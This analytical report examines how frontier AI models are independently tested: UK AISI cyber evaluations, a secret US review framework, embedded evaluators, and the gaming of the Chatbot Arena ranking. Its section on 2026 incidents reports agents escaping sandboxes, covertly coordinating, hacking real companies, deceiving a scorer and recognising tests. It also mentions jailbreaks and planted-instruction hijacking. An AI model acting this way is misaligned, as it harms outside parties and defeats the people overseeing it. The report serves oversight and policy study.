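The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AI Security Institute staff concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but they couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test may also have understated the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

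UK AISI's cyber test results are only partly comparable with those for earlier models, because the institute has kept adding harder tests and gave some older models a much smaller token budget. Stephenson Harwood therefore overstates the continuity when it credits the institute with running the same tests since 2023. The comparison with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is sound, because all three models had ten runs with the same token limit. A single tester using one method can avoid much of the trouble the Network's members had in matching their set-ups, but everyone else then depends on that tester's choices.

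*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model in development). It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise on The Last Ones alone is weak evidence of improvement. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, two equally good versions would differ at least this much about 37% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had finished it before.

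UK AISI used the April results to urge organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. It also decided to build simulations with active defenders, because undefended ones would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. There is no sign that the published evaluation changed Anthropic's release plans. It appeared after Anthropic announced the model, though UK AISI may have shared findings privately beforehand.

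### What developers fixed

The best-documented fixes come from 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* describes a CAISI test of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software for its user. The testers found two unknown security flaws and combined them with a hijacking attack, in which an outsider plants text that gives the agent new instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports. Anthropic reported the same month that the institutes' testers had found a jailbreak so general that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

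Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to report. They are still good evidence that outside testers find flaws the developer has missed. But a developer would want to repair these flaws anyway, and could do so without giving up a product. The accounts don't show that an institute can persuade a company to delay a release when the problem has no quick repair.

In June 2026 the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they returned, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The government's power to do this came from trade law, and a testing agreement would not have provided it.

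### The American framework of 2026

That same month the White House set out to make the government's contacts with developers more regular. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to produce a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses the tests to decide whether a system counts as a covered frontier model.

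The access lasts up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. A developer that offered only three days would still comply with the order. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the shorter period because laboratories could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a release. He also said that the framework was only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", so routine updates would fall outside it.

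The agencies met their deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft by then. But the White House has kept the text secret, and outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended its briefings. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing several attendees, reported that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

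Open models are excluded, which is odd because testing before release arguably matters more for them. After a bad result, a developer can withdraw a closed model or add a filter, but it can't recall open model files that people have already downloaded.

A developer that declines faces no penalty under the order, which rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. The public might not find out either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even say whether a company took part. However, the same government that now invites companies to volunteer also imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, so a developer could reasonably conclude that refusing is riskier than it appears from the order.

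The secrecy has drawn critics with very different politics. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders won't know the criteria, the companies involved or the partners who get early access. The reasons for hiding test items don't apply to the rules for who takes part and what happens afterwards. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House showed the companies the final document at a meeting but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so even they have largely had to rely on memory for what they agreed to.

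### When silence counts as bad news

Economic theory suggests that voluntary testing should achieve more than this. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if a seller can prove its quality cheaply, buyers should take silence as a bad sign, which pushes nearly every seller to disclose.

Suppose five developers have models with safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. All numbers in this example are invented. Each developer knows its own score, and an arena can confirm it at no cost. Developers can refuse the test but can't fake the result. Buyers pay in proportion to a model's score, and they assume an untested model has the average score of all the untested models.

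| Scores of the untested models | Value that buyers give each of them | Who would gain from a test |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

The developers with scores of 90 and 70 join so that buyers won't assume their models are average, which lowers the average among the untested models. The developer with 50 then has a reason to join, and so does the one with 30. Although the arena requires nobody to join, only the worst model remains untested, and buyers can work out its score from its absence.

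Fewer developers join when testing takes staff time, delays release and risks a leak. Suppose these burdens are equivalent to losing 15 points for each developer. The top three still join. The developer with 30 would be left with 15 after testing, but it gets 20 by staying untested alongside the worst one, so both stay out. Cutting the American review from 90 days to 30 therefore makes joining more attractive, though it also gives the testers less time to find anything.

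Refusals do more damage when buyers can't tell them apart from models the scheme doesn't cover. Suppose there are ten developers, two with each score, and the scheme covers only one model in each pair. If the covered developers with scores of 90, 70 and 50 join, seven models remain untested: the five outside the scheme, and the covered ones with 30 and 10. Buyers value each of these at the group's average score, (250 + 40) / 7 ≈ 41, so the two covered developers that refused are better off than if they had been tested. Even a model with a true score of 10 is valued at 41. Ronald Dye published the general form of this result in 1985.

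Buyers also have to interpret a missing result correctly, and people often don't. In a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people who received no information weren't suspicious enough, so those with bad news gained by withholding it. A hacking test makes interpretation harder because a hospital manager may not know what a score of 73% on expert-level tasks means for the hospital, let alone what a missing score means. A high score is also ambiguous, since the same skill that alarms a regulator may attract a customer who wants software to find weaknesses in its own network.

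Finally, if buyers want the most capable model regardless of its safety, a developer loses nothing by refusing the test, even if everyone knows that it refused and why. Buyers are likely to disregard safety when an accident would harm other people rather than themselves.

The American framework fails on nearly all these counts. When a new model is released with no mention of a review, buyers can't tell whether the developer refused one, the model fell outside the definition, or the government reviewed it without saying so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but he was free not to disclose this, and a company's description of its own review isn't a test result. An arena could fix much of this with little effort by publishing which models it had asked to test and how their developers responded,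 even if it kept the scores confidential.

### Dependence on governments and developers

A government testing body depends on the state for its funding and mission, and both can change quickly. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and took on its current role in 2025. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though this report still calls it CAISI. The new name fits a September order, described in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

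The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on individual AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to findings being softened or suppressed. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

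CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows how hard it is to separate a government's measurements from its interests. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the Chinese models behind on performance, cost and security. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider. CAISI also tested how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

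Open-source developers objected that CAISI had presented ordinary weaknesses of downloadable models as a foreign threat. Three of the four American models were closed, and their developers can surround them with filters that a downloaded model lacks. The choice of topics is also a problem, because CAISI tested for only one government's propaganda. Some of the benchmarks were private, so outsiders couldn't repeat those tests. These problems don't make the figures wrong, and the gap between 94% and 8% is large. DeepSeek's weights are public, so another institute could run its own jailbreak test on the same model. A buyer in a third country has good reason to want that second test, because a department whose job is to promote American industry chose what to test and announced the results.

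A government tester also depends on the companies for access, and a company could punish an unwelcome finding by supplying its next model late or withholding the version without safeguards. No developer is widely known to have done this to CAISI or UK AISI. That is only mildly reassuring, because the terms of access are largely private, so retaliation could go unnoticed, and an institute that softened a report to keep its access would leave no trace. Publishing when each model arrived, and in what form, would at least reveal any pattern of late or restricted access.

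CAISI's lack of money makes this dependence worse, since it can't easily replace a developer's help with its own work. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be public-spirited, and the centre plainly needs money, but it puts CAISI in the uncomfortable position of testing a company that is also an ally in its budget negotiations.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

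In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why it isn't enough to test a finished model, which is roughly what the American framework calls for. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from such work, but the argument fits that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company while OpenAI was still testing them.

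At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to having an outside auditor or evaluator check that their controls work, and to giving the findings to a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can pick its own examiner and agree on the scope of its own review.

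Anthropic moved first, naming Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. METR will publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is also an evaluator, and Anthropic says it is in early talks with several more organisations.

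The two main appointments differ considerably in independence. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may not strictly be dependent, but it still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic satisfied.

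Each of the two companies also expects to put at least $1 billion into AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, or twenty times CAISI's annual budget.

METR has less of a commercial conflict of interest but far fewer people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs puts METR's team at six and argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure. Even with access to everything, six people can read only a little of it, so someone has to choose what they read.

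Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims, such as that monitoring covers all internal use of a model, and that evaluators try to confirm or refute each one and publish the result. This gives a small team something definite to check, and a refuted claim is hard to explain away. But because the developer writes the claims, it could make them narrow and leave out the subject it least wants examined. An arena could reduce that risk by writing a common list of questions that every developer has to answer.

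In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Embedded evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look, and one of the dismissed employees said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. A developer could address that fear by publishing a rule on what its employees may tell an evaluator.

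On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presents it as meeting the White House Accord, which asks for less. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to the fuller version.

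METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so for the first time one outside organisation could investigate the same questions inside two leading rivals. But if OpenAI gives it less access than Anthropic does, METR may find fewer problems at OpenAI only because it could see less. METR will need to state in its reports what it asked to see at each company and what each refused.

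## Agents that broke out of evaluations in 2026

Because an AI agent acts through computers and its test also runs on computers, it may look for the answers instead of solving the task, tamper with the program that scores it, or attack a system unrelated to the test. The risk is greatest in tests of hacking ability, where the task is to break into something and the testers have often switched off the model's safeguards. People outside the test then depend on the test environment to protect them, and in several tests in 2026 it failed.

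### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and went looking for solutions on other companies' systems. Their main target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

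Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find out. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but those on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

The choice of tasks probably made things worse, because an agent that couldn't solve a task legitimately had no good way to give up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

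OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents.

### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. UK AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

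Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, which makes this large difference between the models hard to interpret. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view, and UK AISI found other agents using accounts and instructions from earlier runs. An arena that tests rival models on the same task would have to prevent agents from using what other runs left behind, both for safety and to keep the results comparable.

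### One contractor, four developers

Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, builds simulated networks where developers can test their models' hacking ability. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Irregular's clients, and Google has also used the company. Models from all four developers reached real systems during Irregular's tests.

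After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own past test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. All six runs involved Irregular's environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. In the worst case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious software that the model had published ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

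The other developers' cases were similar. An OpenAI model broke into a real website with the same name as the test's fictional target. Meta's Muse Spark entered another company's systems and modified part of them, according to The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test*. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, but Google said the model stopped each time before doing further damage, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

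Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, in which its engineers had unknowingly given a fictional company the name of a real website. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios and only one involved the shared name. All three had an open internet connection in common.

Only Irregular could see every customer's tests, yet a customer found the problem. Irregular explains that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run, and that its logs are full of attacks that are part of the tests. A monitor that caught every break-out but wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary runs would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one in 10,000 runs. Checking whether any traffic leaves the test network is much easier, since none should leave a sealed test.

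Once someone had noticed the problem, sharing a contractor helped, because the contractor could pass on the warning and make one fix for every customer. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular then cut off internet access for all the models it tests.

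Testing separately wasn't reliably safer, as the time each tester took to stop shows.

| Who ran the tests | First known unauthorised activity online | Tests stopped | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26 May | From 19 July | A security alert, after earlier warnings |
| Irregular | April | From 23 July | Anthropic's review of old runs |
| UK AISI | 25 July | 28 July | A security alert |

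UK AISI did best, but three days is still a long time for an agent to be contacting strangers. The institute also relied on general security monitoring because nobody was watching the evaluation itself.

Whether pooling tests is wise depends on how much safer the shared environment is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four developers use separate environments, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious leak in a given year. On average, 0.4 developers will have a leak that year, and the chance that all four will is 1 in 10,000. If they move to one shared environment with a 5% chance of a serious leak that affects everyone, the average falls to 0.2, but the chance that all four are affected rises to 1 in 20. A shared failure could also halt everyone's tests at once.

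An arena could get much of the benefit by sharing containment rules and warnings while its members keep separate test environments. A mistake in the shared rules could still affect every member. For example, UK AISI's combination of internet access and disabled safeguards was common practice at the time.

### Models that recognise a test

In Irregular's tests, models mistook real systems for part of an exercise. Evaluators have worried more that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

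Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Recognising a test also seems to affect behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, when they are aware of being tested.

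An independent test could lose its advantage if models recognise it and behave well. In the invented example from the first section, dangerous models passed the independent test 20% of the time, so a model that passed had a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and always behaves well when it does. Its chance of passing rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to 0.06 / 0.915, or about 6.6%. That is worse than the 5.5% for the developer's own lenient test, if models don't recognise that one.

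A common, well-known test is especially vulnerable, because papers about it and old copies of its tasks end up online. After reaching the internet, some of OpenAI's agents read the ExploitGym paper and code. They concluded that the scoring program would check how they had found the answer as well as whether it was right. Many already had the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and that they spent much of the remaining time trying to deceive the scorer.

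An arena can keep its questions and scoring code private even if it publishes its general method. NIST suggests that test developers could share solutions only on request, so that models don't find them during a test. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in August with Singapore's institute and others, in which outsiders test a Gemini model on questions that Google can't see. Even then, the model may work out that it is being tested. The standard prompts and settings that make an arena's results comparable would also make its tests easier to recognise, so the arena would need to vary how the tests look and compare the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

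More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise as tests, but they also make containment more important. Mythos 5 at one point reasoned that publishing its malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A model that has encountered many realistic simulations has more reason to mistake the real internet for another one.

### Halts and new safeguards

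Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It soon resumed internal tests, but Reuters reports that it paused external tests of unreleased models for "several weeks" and had resumed them by 31 August with new safeguards. During those weeks, Anthropic lacked one of its main sources of independent evidence about what its next models could do.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes a later statement in which the company still blamed poor operational security but also cited two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave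 no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It now tests models with a deliberately misconfigured hacking task to see what they do when they can't succeed within the rules.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. UK AISI is building finer controls on internet access, and its testers will have to justify that access each time. It is also building live monitoring that can block an agent's actions.

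### What an arena would need

Containment rules should block internet access by default and allow only named sites when a test needs them. Before each run, testers should check every route out of the environment instead of relying on a contractor's or prompt's description of it. They should also clear any messages or credentials left from earlier runs. The instructions should specify what is out of bounds, and agents should get credit for reporting that a task is broken. These checks take time, and Irregular says developers usually want results in 48 to 72 hours, so an arena would have to be willing to deliver results later than that.

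Incident reports need fixed deadlines and minimum content requirements, because those involved have reasons to say little. Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins only in September, after a newspaper report, and said it hadn't needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about another incident, in which its agents took over a wiki to use as a message board. Irregular has not published how many incidents there were, and computer scientist Alan Woodward complained about its postmortem that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader" (The Record, *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). UK AISI, by contrast, named the models and counted the runs and actions.

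Outside investigators also need to set their own scope. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that three people spent at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the missed warnings of May and June and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has said that a full investigation could take months but that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. An arena could require a short report to the victims and all its members within days, and a full report later. It would also need more than one organisation to investigate, since Anthropic and UK AISI also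 turned to METR for their reviews.

Liability is mostly unsettled. The organisations that the models attacked never agreed to take part in a test, and The Record reported that it was unclear whether any of them might sue or whether the authorities had opened investigations into the Irregular cases. In those cases, the developers supplied models with reduced safeguards and Irregular ran the network. Developers would have less reason to warn an arena about a model's known misbehaviour if the arena bore the whole cost of such a failure, and the arena would have less reason to check its network connections if the developers did. Under a sensible agreement, insurance or a common fund would pay the victim first, and the money would then be recovered from whoever controlled the safeguard that failed. The agreement would bind only the parties that signed it, so a victim could still go to court.

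Someone on duty must have the authority to stop a run without asking the developer or the team waiting for the result. A different person should approve the restart. Developers can agree to both rules by contract when they join the arena, so no new law is needed. But the contract would cover only the arena's own tests, so it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in tests that OpenAI was running itself.

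## Chatbot Arena and the gaming of a public ranking

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. It covers developers from several countries, applies the same rules to all of them and publishes the results, so it comes close to a shared evaluation arena, although a private company runs it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 and later formed a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in 2026. A high rank brings publicity, users and investors, so developers have a reason to look for ways to raise their scores.

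### From votes to scores

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena collects votes. A visitor types a question, and two models chosen by the site answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model can't win on its reputation.

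Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks sports players. It gives each AI model a score R and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. On the site's scale, which Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace to the Elo ratings used in chess, the formula is

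P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A program then finds the set of scores that makes the actual votes most likely.

*AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fifth with 1,507 in the last week of November 2026. The 20-point gap gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−20/400)) ≈ 0.53, so Gemini should win about 53 of every 100 decided votes between them. Against the tenth model, which had 1,501 points, Gemini should still win only about 54. A few points can therefore move a model several places without most users noticing a difference in quality.

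The formula can also compare models that have never been matched against each other. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula implies that A would beat C about 69% of the time. But this works only if all the votes measure the same thing.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. They disclose this interest, and much of their evidence comes from public data.

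The team's most serious finding was that developers could privately test unreleased models under code names, see how they scored, and release whichever they liked, while the other scores stayed secret. Between January and March 2025, the team found 27 such models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because the team identified the developers by asking the models who had made them.

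Cohere entered two identical copies of one of its models to see how much a second attempt could help. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Developers also learn from taking part because they see the questions users ask their models. The team estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. One reason is that the site showed some developers' models much more often. At its peak, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of a day's contests, compared with 3.3% for one from Reka, a small startup. Developers that ran their models on their own servers also saw every question those models received, while those whose models ran on another company's servers could often request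 only 20% of the data.

Old questions help a developer prepare for new ones because users repeat themselves. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues measured the possible benefit by training three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training mix came from Chatbot Arena. They tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with another AI model judging the answers. They also tested them on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

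| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score fell slightly, so the model had improved at this kind of question but not in general.

The last finding is that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names. It had retired 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. This can distort the ranking because a retired model keeps a score based on old questions while the questions change. For example, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was unusually good at Russian would get no credit for that if it had already been retired. In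 a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through also changed the order of the others.

### The best of ten equal models

Private testing can raise a score even if no variant is better than the rest. Suppose a developer tests ten variants that all have a true score of 1,500 points, and luck in the voting gives each measured score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured score will average about 1,515. In the November standings, an extra 15 points would have moved the tenth-ranked model to third.

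| Equal variants tested | Average amount by which the best score is too high |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |

A standard deviation of 10 is realistic for a short test. Between two equal models, one vote is like a coin toss, and each point of difference in score changes the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points. After n votes, the standard deviation of a model's score is therefore roughly 0.5 / (0.00144 × √n) points. This falls to 10 points after about 1,200 votes, slightly more than the 1,000 the site requires.

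New votes reduce this advantage, because the variant that was lucky in testing is no more likely than the others to be lucky again. If the site keeps the 1,200 test votes and adds 10,800 new ones, the average error falls to a tenth of its original size, or 1.5 points. If it discards the test votes and counts only the new ones, the average error falls to zero.

Real variants differ, however, so a developer that tests ten of them will also tend to find one that voters truly prefer. New votes won't remove that part of the gain.

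### LMArena's reply and the new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that private testing has only a small effect, which is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and then shrinks towards zero. The rough method above gives 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's figure is plausible. LMArena also has the stronger argument about Singh and colleagues' simulation of the gain. The result depends on how widely they assumed the variants' scores would vary, and their preprint gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20.

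LMArena is less convincing about the identical copies. It correctly points out that the two scores were within the margin of error, but a developer that may keep the higher score and hide the lower one benefits from that error.

The two sides' estimates of the shares of data are closer than they seem. LMArena objects to a figure of 8.8% for open models and says the correct figure is 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding Singh and colleagues' separate estimate of 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.5%.

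The company also says that the training experiment doesn't show a gain on Chatbot Arena itself, because it used an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues had already reported a 98.6% correlation between rankings on ArenaHard and those on the site. That correlation could weaken once developers train for the test, since a model might learn to give answers that the judge rates higher than people do. The experiment is good evidence that the data help with such questions, but it doesn't show how many points they would add on the public ranking.

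As for favouritism, LMArena says that any developer could test models privately, that it published its policy in March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew about the option. The Decoder also quotes LMArena's operators defending private testing on principle, saying that if it helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

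This defence works only if users get the model voters liked. In April 2025 Meta's Maverick reached second place, and users were puzzled because it didn't seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

Arena's rules have since become stricter. Under the version it published on 30 April 2026, the site keeps a public list of retired models. If a developer tested a model privately, the model gets only a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after its release. A developer that wants a public score shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has started.

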